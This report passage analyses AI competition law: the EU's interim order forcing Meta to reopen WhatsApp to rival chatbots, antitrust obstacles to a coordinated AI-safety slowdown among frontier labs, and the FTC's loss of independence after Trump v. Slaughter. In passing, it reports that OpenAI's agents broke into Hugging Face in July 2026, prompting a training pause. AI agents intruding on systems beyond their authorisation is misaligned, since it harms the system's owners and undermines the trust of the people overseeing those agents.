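| Italy | December 2025 | Paid from 16 February 2026, free since 13 May |
| Other EEA countries | June 2026 | Banned from 15 January, paid from 11 March, free since 13 May |
| Brazil | January 2026 | Paid since 11 March |
| Türkiye | May 2026 | Free since 15 October |
| Countries where no law or order requires access | None | Banned |

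Access depends on the country code of the user's phone number. A Californian start-up can therefore offer its assistant to WhatsApp users with Italian numbers, but not to those with American numbers.

In Brazil, two chatbot companies, Luzia and Zapia, complained to the competition authority, CADE, in November 2025. In January, CADE's investigators ordered Meta to suspend the ban, but a court overturned that order. CADE's tribunal later reinstated the duty to give access, and Meta allowed access but charged a fee. In April the tribunal ruled that the fee also broke the order and upheld a daily fine of 250,000 reais (roughly $50,000) until Meta complied, according to CADE. Six months later, Meta's price list still included charges for Brazil.

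The European Commission can threaten much larger penalties. It can fine a company that disobeys an interim order up to 10 percent of its annual revenue, and add daily penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily revenue. With Meta's 2025 revenue of about $200 billion, the daily penalties could reach about $27 million. The larger penalties may help explain why Meta dropped its fee in Europe but not in Brazil.

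### When an authority may act before it has proof

In the Google search case, remedies took effect more than five years after the complaint. In the WhatsApp case, the Commission issued its interim order six months after opening the case, because an interim order requires less proof than a final decision. To issue one, the Commission must show that the company's conduct breaks competition law "at first sight" and that there is an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition.

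In *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), the European Commission applied this test and found that Meta had probably dominated the market for consumer messaging apps in the EEA since at least January 2023. People need the app their contacts use, so few leave WhatsApp for a competitor. Meta had then closed an interface it had built for other companies and opened to them.

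That history makes the case against Meta easier to prove. Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* explains that a dominant company that has never shared its infrastructure generally has to do so only if competitors can't manage without it. The threshold is lower when a company withdraws access it has already given. Wolters Kluwer cites a similar precedent involving Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps in cars, which Google had also designed for other developers to use.

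The Commission considered the case urgent because it thought small companies could still challenge large ones in the market for AI assistants, but perhaps not for long. A chatbot that loses its route to users also loses the data and revenue it needs to improve. A final decision several years later could reopen WhatsApp to rival chatbots, but it would be too late for any start-up that had already closed. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, Ribera (2026) warned that by then the market "could have tipped".

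EU judges recognised this power in 1980, and legislators wrote it into a regulation in 2003, according to Tech Policy Press' *WhatsApp as a stress test for interim measures*. Before the WhatsApp case, the Commission had used it only once since 2003, against the chip maker Broadcom in 2019. Steptoe notes that the Broadcom decision extended the idea of urgent harm to damage that builds up gradually, which suits a market where rivals lose users month by month.

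Interim measures can fail in court. In 2001 the Commission imposed them on IMS Health, which sold data on pharmaceutical sales. Within months a court suspended the measures because it seriously doubted the legal reasoning and did not consider the harm irreparable. The Commission eventually withdrew them.

An authority may want to act before it is sure that conduct is illegal. Let p be the probability that the conduct is illegal, H the lasting harm if the authority waits, and C the cost of an order that turns out to be wrong. Acting is better on average if p × H > (1 − p) × C. If p is 40 percent, H is €500 million and C is €100 million, waiting has an expected cost of €200 million and acting has one of €60 million, so the authority should act even though the conduct is probably legal. If C were €400 million, the expected cost of acting would rise to €240 million and the authority should wait.

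In the WhatsApp case, C looks fairly small because the order restores an arrangement that Meta had chosen. But even if Meta wins in the end, it may never recover the fees it loses in the meantime. Other companies may also conclude that it's safer never to open an interface than to open one and risk being unable to close it.

### Meta's defence

Meta said that chatbots "put a strain on our systems that they were not designed to support", according to Reuters' *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots* (2025). This is plausible, since a person may exchange hundreds of messages with an assistant but only a few with an airline. But Meta could have limited messages instead of banning the chatbots. It was also willing to carry the traffic for a fee, so the problem seems to have been partly cost. The Commission rejected the technical argument in its full decision,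 published in October 2026, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

Meta also argued that rivals don't need WhatsApp, because they can reach people through their own apps and websites. This argument is much more convincing for OpenAI, whose ChatGPT already leads the market, than for a small company that built its product around messaging. Meta is also a challenger in the market for assistants, and keeping ChatGPT out of WhatsApp could help Meta AI compete with it. The order may therefore protect the market leader along with the start-ups. Steptoe expects the final decision to depend on whether rivals need WhatsApp or merely find it attractive.

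Meta's complaint about price has become stronger since the order. Meta called free access "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay" (Chan, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, 2026). On 1 October, Meta resumed charging ordinary businesses for their replies to customers, so a European hotel may have to pay for the kind of message that a chatbot developer can send for free.

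Poke told MLex that it would accept "reasonable" charges, preferably per user rather than per message. A temporary cap on the fee might have protected small developers and still covered some of Meta's costs. But the Commission would first have had to calculate a reasonable fee, and disputes over it could have taken up much of the time the interim order was supposed to save.

Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to its law firm, Slaughter and May. The court had not ruled by early December.

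### Replacing lawsuits with rules

Even a fast interim order comes after the company has acted, and the full investigation has no deadline. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the American law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, instead proposes rules set in advance. It divides the AI industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications, and draws on the laws that governed railways, telephone networks and other utilities. The proposed tools include separation of business lines, non-discrimination rules, interoperability requirements and public provision.

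Separation prevents a company that controls one layer from competing in another that depends on it. The obvious place to apply it is between cloud computing and the layers above, since many model developers rent computing power from their rivals. A cloud company with no stake in any model would have no reason to favour one. But separation would also cut model developers off from the cloud profits that pay for much of their training. Applying separation to WhatsApp would make Meta choose between running the app and offering an assistant in it.

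A non-discrimination rule lets a company stay in both businesses but requires it to treat all customers alike. It suits chips and cloud computing, where suppliers can decide who gets scarce capacity first, and models that other companies build products on. Equal treatment may not be enough, as the WhatsApp fee shows. If Meta charged every assistant €0.0572 per reply, including Meta AI, Luzia would lose that money while Meta would be paying itself. A regulator would also have to control the size of the fee or combine the rule with separation.

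Interoperability means that products from different companies work together. In cloud computing, it would let a customer move its work to another provider without rewriting its software. Common interfaces between models and applications would let a developer replace one model with another. Both would make it easier to leave a supplier that raises its prices, although someone has to update the standards as the technology changes.

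Under public provision, the state itself could offer universities and small companies computing power, data or even a public model. This would add an alternative to the three large cloud companies, but a public data centre would probably still buy its chips from Nvidia. A public model would also need a way to reach users, so it wouldn't solve the problem that Luzia and Poke had.

### What the Digital Markets Act covers

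The EU already has rules of this kind in its Digital Markets Act, passed in 2022. The act imposes a fixed list of duties on "gatekeepers", companies that the Commission has designated because they control important routes between businesses and consumers. Under the act, the Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has an annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and runs a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.

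Meta is a gatekeeper under the EU's Digital Markets Act, but none of the act's duties fitted the WhatsApp case. As Steptoe explains, the act requires gatekeepers to connect their messaging services with rival ones, so a person using another messenger can write to a friend on WhatsApp. That duty doesn't cover AI assistants' access to WhatsApp's business interface. The Commission therefore had to rely on ordinary antitrust law.

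The act is more useful for operating systems, because it requires gatekeepers to give other companies access to the phone features that their own services use. In July 2026 the Commission specified what Google must do to let rival assistants compete on equal terms on Android, according to Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*. A rival assistant may therefore have a lasting right to use features of an Android phone, while its access to WhatsApp depends on a temporary order.

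It is unclear whether the act covers chatbots. Its list of services includes search engines, browsers, cloud computing and virtual assistants, but has no separate category for generative AI. A chatbot comes under the act only if it fits a listed category and the Commission designates its owner as a gatekeeper for that service. Chips are not on the list, and neither are models that developers rent to other companies.

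### Assistants as the next point of control

This gap will matter more if people start using assistants to act for them. The Open Markets Institute predicts in a November 2026 report on AI agents that assistants will become the next point of control. Someone who searches for a hotel today can compare a page of results, but an agent might choose the hotel, book it and pay, so hotels would compete to be chosen by the agent. The agent's owner could charge hotels for recommendations, favour its own booking service or leave out companies that refuse its terms.

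As the owner of WhatsApp, Meta decides which assistants can reach users there. Through Meta AI, it could then also decide which shops and hotels reach them. A duty to admit rival assistants addresses only the first kind of control. Limiting the second would require a rule against Meta favouring its own services, or a way for users to move an assistant's memory and settings to a competitor.

The prediction assumes that people will rely mainly on one agent. They might instead use several, as many travellers already do with booking sites, and then no single agent could shut a hotel out. Switching will be harder if an agent stores years of personal history and has permission to use someone's email and bank account.

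### The case against early rules

Rules written early can tie a market to the products that existed at the time. The Digital Markets Act is already an example, since its messaging duty covers messages between people but not messages to a chatbot. Detailed rules for today's chatbots could look just as dated once agents take over their work. Goldstein and Salib oppose utility-style regulation of AI models for a similar reason.

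Rules can also protect large companies from small ones. A compliance cost of €5 million a year would be 10 percent of revenue for a start-up with sales of €50 million, but 0.005 percent for a company with sales of €100 billion. The Digital Markets Act mostly avoids this by exempting companies below its thresholds.

The thresholds don't prevent a gatekeeper from holding back a product. Apple said on 8 June 2026 that the act had forced it to postpone its new assistant, Siri AI, in the EU. The Commission rejected that claim the next day, according to Agence Europe's *Meta has five days to restore free access to its WhatsApp platform*. Apple has an interest in blaming the law, but European users have to wait regardless of who is right.

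These objections apply more to AI models than to messaging apps and phones. The leading AI model changes within months, so a rule designed around today's leader could soon bind the wrong company. WhatsApp has held its position in Europe for years, and Apple and Google have dominated phones for years too. A permanent duty on these companies to admit rival assistants on equal terms is less likely to become outdated, and each start-up would not have to wait for a new order.

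Authorities will probably keep using interim measures for newer services. Ribera said the Commission would do so again in similar circumstances. The Turkish Competition Authority imposed such measures on Google in November 2026 over AI Overviews and AI Mode in its search engine.

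## An agreement among AI companies to slow down: when antitrust stands in the way of safety

Competition authorities acted against Meta because it shut rivals out. Antitrust law is even stricter about rivals that agree to hold back. This became a problem for AI companies in 2026, when several of their leaders wanted the whole industry to slow down for safety. Six days after the best-known proposal, four customers sued, alleging an illegal pact.

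### Why no company wants to slow down alone

Suppose two developers, A and B, must each choose between racing and slowing down to make their models safer. The numbers in the table are invented. Each combines a company's profit with its share of the harm from an accident, and A's number comes first in each pair.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

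Companies A and B would both rather slow down together (a payoff of 3 each) than race (1 each). But A does better by racing whether B slows down (4 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0). B faces the same choice, so both race. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied to the AI companies.

Verification can change the outcome. Suppose inspectors would notice within days if A broke a promise to slow down, and B would then start racing too. A's payoff from cheating might fall from 4 to 2, so A would do better by keeping the promise. A still wouldn't slow down first, since it would get 0 if B kept racing. The two need to commit at the same time, and an agreement is the obvious way to do that.

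The same table describes a price cartel if "slows down" becomes "charges a high price". The companies still gain by cooperating, and each still has a reason to cheat. But a price cartel only costs customers money, while a slowdown makes them wait for better products and may protect them and many other people from an accident.

In practice the dilemma is less strict than the table suggests, because companies do sometimes slow down alone, at least briefly, when an accident could seriously harm them. OpenAI paused training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and in September it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Longer pauses are harder. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, asked all labs to pause training for six months, and none did.

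### What the companies asked for

In June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios. It said it expected to slow down or stop temporarily if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also proposed mandatory testing for dangerous capabilities and giving the government power to block models that fail (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

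In July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to slow automated AI development. They wrote that competition kept any company from slowing down by itself. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped with the wording.

Amodei went further on 12 September, in an essay calling for industry-wide cooperation. He wanted the government to mediate, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported the idea the same day. Altman later said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption. An OpenAI executive then confirmed that the company had already been working with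 Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. On 29 September he and a group of executives signed an accord at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia as signatories. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. None of the reported steps involves slowing down. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary, and some companies were already doing part of what it describes.

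Amodei's November plan for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, could require a developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. The shift from talks between companies to a law matters a great deal for antitrust.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, began in a federal court in California on 18 September. Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They say that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to improve their products more slowly, and that this makes the subscriptions worth less. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption.

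The plaintiffs' evidence consists almost entirely of public statements and press reports, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as the acceptance. They also cite his request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the plan was legally risky. Company lawyers may conclude that it is dangerous even to ask whether a safety agreement is legal.

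The plaintiffs still have a lot to prove. Executives can welcome an essay without promising each other anything, and the weeks of joint work could have been on safety tests that slow nobody down. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all released new leading models in October and November, which also makes it harder to show that a pact delayed anything.

### How American law treats a joint pause

A company that decides alone to delay a model breaks no antitrust law, because section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements. Suppose two companies each have a better model ready in March and agree to hold them back until September. For six months their customers pay for older models, and neither company has to cut its prices to keep up with the other. Lawyers call this an output restriction, and it is similar to how oil cartels raise prices by pumping less.

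Courts usually condemn agreements to restrict output under the per se rule, without weighing harms against benefits. The Supreme Court explained in a 1984 case against the NCAA, the college sports association, that such practices are very likely to harm competition. It still weighed harms against benefits in that case, because sports teams can't hold a league without agreeing on some rules. AI companies can sell their products without agreeing on anything, so this exception offers them little help.

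Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the legal risk of a pause depends on its design. He discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop developing similar models. Work resumes once the developers have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

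Developers face little antitrust risk if each decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure. They face the most risk if they sign a formal contract with one another. A middle option is for each developer to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and order the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

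A pause holds only if the companies commit to it, check on each other and punish cheating. The documents that record these arrangements would also prove to a court that the companies had an agreement. A vague understanding is legally safer, but no one has much reason to trust it.

The damages could be large. If a court found that 20 million subscribers had each overpaid by $2 a month for six months, the loss would be $240 million. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their damages, so the companies would owe $720 million. In the payoff table, an expected legal cost of more than 2 per company makes a joint slowdown worse than racing.

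### Why safety is a weak defence

Even under the more lenient rule of reason, a court might refuse to count safety as a benefit. In the leading case, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that price competition would lead to worse engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition produces better results, so an industry couldn't justify a restraint by arguing that competition in its market was too dangerous.

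This leaves room for arguments that a restraint makes competition work better. AI companies that agree on a common safety test could argue that it helps customers compare products. They would have a much harder time defending a joint delay, because its purpose is to reduce the pressure of competition.

Felstead sees some reason to treat AI differently, since its risks could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product, though a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. A better distinction is that the engineers banned price bidding on every project, dangerous or not, while a pause could apply only to models that had failed a particular test. The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp thinks courts might make an exception for "a sufficiently powerful threat", but a company's lawyers can't be sure of that in advance.

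### When the government gives the order

Felstead argues that most of the antitrust problem would disappear if a statute required developers to stop at a certain level of capability, because companies don't conspire by obeying the same law. Encouragement from officials gives much weaker protection. The White House accord wouldn't excuse a joint pause, since it is voluntary and doesn't call for one.

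No federal official can guarantee that the companies won't be sued over the agreement. Even if the Justice Department promised not to sue, state attorneys general and customers still could.

### Sharing information, setting standards and pausing

The public debate often treats all safety cooperation as one thing, although the legal risks differ widely.

| Cooperation | Example | Likely treatment in court | Main danger to competition |
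|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety information | A developer warns others about a new way to make models misbehave | Rule of reason, usually low risk | Companies also exchange prices or release plans |
| Setting standards | An industry body defines a test for help with biological weapons | Rule of reason, usually lawful if the process is fair | Large companies write tests that rivals can't pass |
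| Agreeing to pause | Developers stop training similar models after one fails a test | Possibly illegal per se | Companies make less and charge more |

Companies already share some information. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only ones already released. Felstead suspects that fear of regulators may have kept them from going further. Six large companies also exchange safety information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum.

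One gap concerns distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Chinese labs have done this on a large scale by using American models under false pretences. Each American company sees only the suspicious accounts on its own service, so the companies could detect more by pooling what they see. The forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that its members had cautiously discussed how to identify distillation, but that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to stop it.

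Stopping foreign labs from copying models might require companies to do more than share information. If one company limits a powerful new model to trusted customers but a competitor sells an equally strong one to everyone, a foreign lab can copy the competitor's. The companies would have to limit access together, which again looks like an output restriction.

Competition and personal rivalries, as well as antitrust, discourage AI companies from sharing information, as Just Security acknowledges. Some of its evidence comes from employees speaking off the record about their lawyers, and the companies may find it convenient to blame the law. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies can already work together more than the debate about a waiver suggests.

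### Hovenkamp's case for standards

Hovenkamp (2026) writes in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* that about 600 private standard-setting organisations operate in the United States. The Supreme Court first approved private standard-setting in 1925, in a case about maple flooring. In *Eliason*, a later case about commercial refrigerators, an appeals court upheld a private body's construction requirements. The court held that a manufacturer challenging such a standard must show either discrimination or that the conduct as a whole was clearly anticompetitive and unreasonable.

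Hovenkamp prefers a standards body to a private pact or legislation. He argues that companies that maximise profit can't be trusted to choose the best pace of innovation, and he expects them to choose one that is much too slow. Congress, in his view, is too political and reacts too late. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, believes that existing law can deal with dangerous AI products, but Hovenkamp points out that lawsuits come after the harm. A standards body can set requirements before a product goes on sale, and its members can agree not to use products that fail. Insurers can add pressure by refusing to cover those products.

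Companies have also abused this system. In *Allied Tube*, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a vote at a fire-safety organisation to keep plastic pipes out of its building code. Sales of plastic pipes grew rapidly after the organisation reversed its decision under threat of an antitrust case. AI would be especially vulnerable to such abuse because many of the people who know how to test frontier models work for the companies that sell them.

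A safety standard can delay a product almost as effectively as a pause. If no current model can pass the required test, no company is allowed to release one. But a company can end the delay for itself by fixing its model, whereas under a pause it has to wait for the others even if its model is safe. A standard therefore rewards companies for solving the safety problem first.

### The remedies on offer

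The Justice Department and the FTC had joint guidelines on cooperation between competitors for more than twenty years, but withdrew them as outdated in December 2024. In July 2026 the agencies were working on new ones, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The agencies could use these to explain when they would judge a safety pause under the rule of reason, but the guidelines wouldn't bind courts, states or private plaintiffs.

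A company can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for the department's view in a business review letter. The answer often takes months, so the process suits a detailed arrangement with an auditor better than an urgent warning.

Congress could instead amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The Act guarantees that courts judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to the actual loss, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests lifting that exclusion for restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk. He would require the process to be transparent, limited in time and open to review.

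Cybersecurity offers a precedent for an exemption. In 2014 the agencies said that antitrust law shouldn't prevent companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Doubts remained, and 20 months later Congress passed a law that expressly allowed such sharing.

| Remedy | Could it help with a joint pause? | Would it stop private lawsuits? |
|---|---|---|
| New guidelines | Yes, by saying how the agencies would judge it | No |
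| Business review letter | Yes, for one specific plan | No |
| Amended research law | Yes, if Congress lifts the exclusion | No, but damages would be lower |
| Senate bill of July 2026 | Yes, after notice to the Justice Department | Yes, if the companies prove their purpose |
| Legal duty to pause | Yes | Largely |

### What the Schiff bill would allow

The most concrete proposal is the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced with two House members on 23 July 2026. The bill covers information sharing, and it would also let companies agree to delay or limit the training, development, testing, use or release of AI.

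The agreement would have to address one of six risks: theft or threatening use of AI by countries such as China, help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, disruption of critical infrastructure, loss of human control, dangerous self-improvement, or unauthorised access. Before a joint delay began, the companies would have to tell the Justice Department which risk they were addressing and what they planned to restrict, but they wouldn't need its approval.

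If someone sues, the companies have to prove that they acted in good faith and that only an insubstantial part of their conduct had another purpose. Even if they can prove this, the attorney general can ask a court to stop a delay that would probably increase the risks overall. A Just Security article supporting the bill calls abuse "highly unlikely" with these safeguards. Its contributors developed an earlier version of the proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which also advised the bill's sponsors.

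The bill's safeguards are weaker for delays than for sharing information. It says that the sharing clause doesn't permit price-fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts, but doesn't say this about the clause on delays. If one company agreed to hold back its coding model and another its medical model, both citing the risk of cyberattacks, each would face less competition in the field where the other had held back. A court could still find that the companies had a commercial purpose, but customers would first have to discover the deal.

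That could be difficult, because the bill keeps the notices secret. It also sets no time limit on a delay and doesn't require an independent evaluator to confirm the danger. Some secrecy makes sense, since a notice might describe a weakness that attackers could use. But the department could publish the names of the companies, the length of the delay and a general description of the risk.

None of these proposals had become law by mid-November. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, but in September the subscribers said that Congress had still not enacted one. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. The agencies had not issued guidance on AI safety cooperation either, and experts in the U.S.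 Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November, were still asking for it. Most of these experts opposed an exemption, and one pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards.

### Would the rules protect the public or the leading companies?

Critics of the AI companies see the request for an exemption as self-serving. The Trump administration dismissed it as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The article describes a request for a broad exemption rather than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC chair, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time. Ferguson had voted against withdrawing the old guidelines, so he isn't opposed to all cooperation between competitors.

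*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse" and offers a way to structure safety talks until "real leadership arrives in Washington". The advantage of this position is that talks can start without giving up the threat of a lawsuit. It is most convincing for talks about tests and accidents, where the legal risk is already low. A binding pause would remain legally risky without a change in the law.

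The companies also have a financial motive to slow down, because training is expensive. If each generation of models costs a company $10 billion to train, a pact that reduces the number it trains in two years from three to two saves it $10 billion. The safety concerns may be sincere too, but a court can't easily tell how much each motive contributed.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects to both regulation and private agreements. He called a possible AI regulator "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and predicted that it would create long queues for approval and a handicap in competing with China (Fortune, 2026). He called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself (*AI leaders beg*, Axios, December 2026). The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares such rules to an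 approval process for generic drugs designed by the makers of the original drugs to keep generics out.

Whether a slowdown protects the leading AI companies depends on which companies it covers. If only the top four agreed to pause and others kept going, the four would lose ground. The best open-weight model is only about three months behind, so its developer could overtake them during a six-month pause. The leaders therefore have good reason to want a slowdown to cover everyone, and a law that stops all developers at the same point could preserve their lead.

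Sacks's argument is strongest against rules with high fixed costs, such as a long approval process for every model. It is weaker against rules that apply only to models with dangerous capabilities, because the leading companies usually develop those models first and would bear most of the delay. Open-weight developers would still have a real grievance under these narrower rules. They can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a regulator might demand more proof of safety from them than from a company that can switch its model off.

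### A slowdown without a cartel

Anthropic says that a credible pause must specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides. An arrangement could answer those questions without letting the companies settle the pace among themselves:

1. A public body, or a standards organisation with enough members from outside the industry, publishes a list of dangerous capabilities and the tests for them.
2. Each developer gives an independent evaluator access to its training records and models, including those it uses only inside the company.
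3. A developer whose model fails stops the dangerous work until it has fixed the problem. The evaluator then tests similar models from other developers, and only those that fail have to stop too.
4. The evaluator warns the other developers about the danger, but doesn't pass on prices, release dates or customer names.
5. The restriction expires after a fixed period unless a public authority extends it and publishes its reasons.

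The third step departs from Alaga and Schuett's scheme, in which one company's failure also stops similar work at other companies. This change makes the arrangement look more like a standard and less like an output restriction, and a company with a safer model could keep selling it. But the arrangement depends entirely on the tests. If they miss a danger, a company that passes will race ahead, and the others will want to follow.

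The arrangement could begin with voluntary contracts and a business review letter, but only a law could bind a developer that refused to join. A law could also exempt companies whose models are far from having the listed capabilities. The evaluator's income shouldn't depend on the developers' goodwill. A public authority could, for example, assign evaluators and set their fees.

Even if American law allowed the agreement, the EU's ban on restrictive agreements would still apply, and Ribera has argued that competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Chinese developers would also have to accept inspections, or the American companies would face the original dilemma again. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump said he had little reason to cooperate further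 while America was ahead.

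## Antitrust enforcers under political control: the US Federal Trade Commission and China's regulator

The Schiff bill would rely on the attorney general to challenge a safety pact that made AI more dangerous. Antitrust law depends on officials' choices about which companies to investigate, which to sue and when to settle. A 1914 statute stopped the president from dismissing the leaders of one American antitrust agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), over such choices. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that protection on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). China's antitrust regulator never had such protection, and its campaign against the country's internet companies is a useful comparison.

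### The dismissals and the ruling

The FTC has five seats, and one party may hold no more than three. Commissioners serve seven-year terms, and Congress let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing them of any of these. He wrote that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

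Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, thanks to a 1935 precedent called *Humphrey's Executor*. President Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner, because he wanted someone friendlier to the New Deal. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Roosevelt. It held that Congress could limit the president's power to fire FTC commissioners because the agency's work was partly legislative and partly judicial, filling in the details of a general law and deciding cases under it.

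The Court has now overruled that decision by six votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts argued that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who needs subordinates to use it and can't be responsible for them if he can't dismiss them. The FTC writes binding rules, investigates companies and takes them to court. Roberts considered these all to be uses of executive power, so the commissioners have to answer to the president.

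Justice Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, replied that the Constitution does not address the matter and leaves it to Congress and the president, who together had created dozens of agencies on the FTC's model. She also pointed out that the limit on party membership means little if a president can fire everyone from the other party. When the Court ruled, the FTC had only two commissioners, both Republicans.

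Justice Gorsuch agreed with the majority but worried about the result. When Congress gave the FTC power to make rules and decide cases, it thought the agency would be independent. The president now controls those powers too, and Congress can hardly take them back because the president can veto the attempt.

### Why the Federal Reserve is different

On the same day, the Court ruled five to four that Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, could stay in office for now. Trump had tried to fire her in August 2025 over alleged mortgage fraud, which she denies. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) explains that the president can still remove a governor only for cause, and must first give notice and a chance to respond. The Court did not decide whether the allegations against Cook are sufficient cause.

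The majority relied on history, placing the Federal Reserve in the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, early central banks that presidents never fully controlled. Sotomayor asked why the danger of political interference should matter for monetary policy but not for other kinds of regulation.

A new agency can't rely on an argument from history. Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, concludes that the decision rules out an independent federal agency for AI, which had been one of the most popular proposals for governing the technology. Under the majority opinion, Congress may still set up independent bodies that assist it and exercise no executive power. Such a body could perhaps examine AI companies and report to Congress, but it couldn't write binding rules or sue anyone.

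### What changes for cases against AI companies

The ruling does not directly affect most of the big AI cases. The Justice Department, which sued Google over search and is asking about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, has always answered to the president. But the FTC has its own suit against Amazon, and in 2024 the two agencies agreed that the FTC would take the lead on Microsoft and OpenAI. In those FTC matters, the president can now dismiss a commissioner for refusing to drop or bring a case.

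The FTC had already given up its independence in practice. Weil notes that its chair, Andrew Ferguson, had called it the "Trump-Vance FTC". The more lasting change concerns future presidents. Debevoise's *Supreme Court Clarifies Presidential Removal Authority* (2026) advises companies to expect larger policy shifts between administrations and a bigger role for the White House.

Political control matters because antitrust cases can outlast the administration that files them. Suppose each new administration has a 70 percent chance of continuing its predecessor's case. A case that spans two changes of administration then has only a 49 percent chance of surviving (0.7 × 0.7), which gives the defendant a good reason to delay. But cases can survive political control. Trump's first administration filed the Google search case, Biden's won it, and Trump's second is asking for tougher remedies.

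Two days after the ruling, the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI, in which it argued that the FTC Act can override state laws that conflict with federal regulation (Axios, *What the Supreme Court's decision means for the FTC*, 2026). Branch (2026), in *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter*, points out that the act has no express provision for this, as the FTC acknowledges, and that the statement closely follows the White House's AI policy. The FTC must have drafted the statement before the ruling, so it is better evidence of how the agency already worked than of the ruling's effects.

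### Who can still act

Judges still decide whether a company broke the law, so a president who wants to punish an AI company through antitrust has to prove a violation, and the company can appeal. But judges can't make the government file a case it doesn't want. They can therefore protect a president's enemies from attacks better than they can prevent favours for friends.

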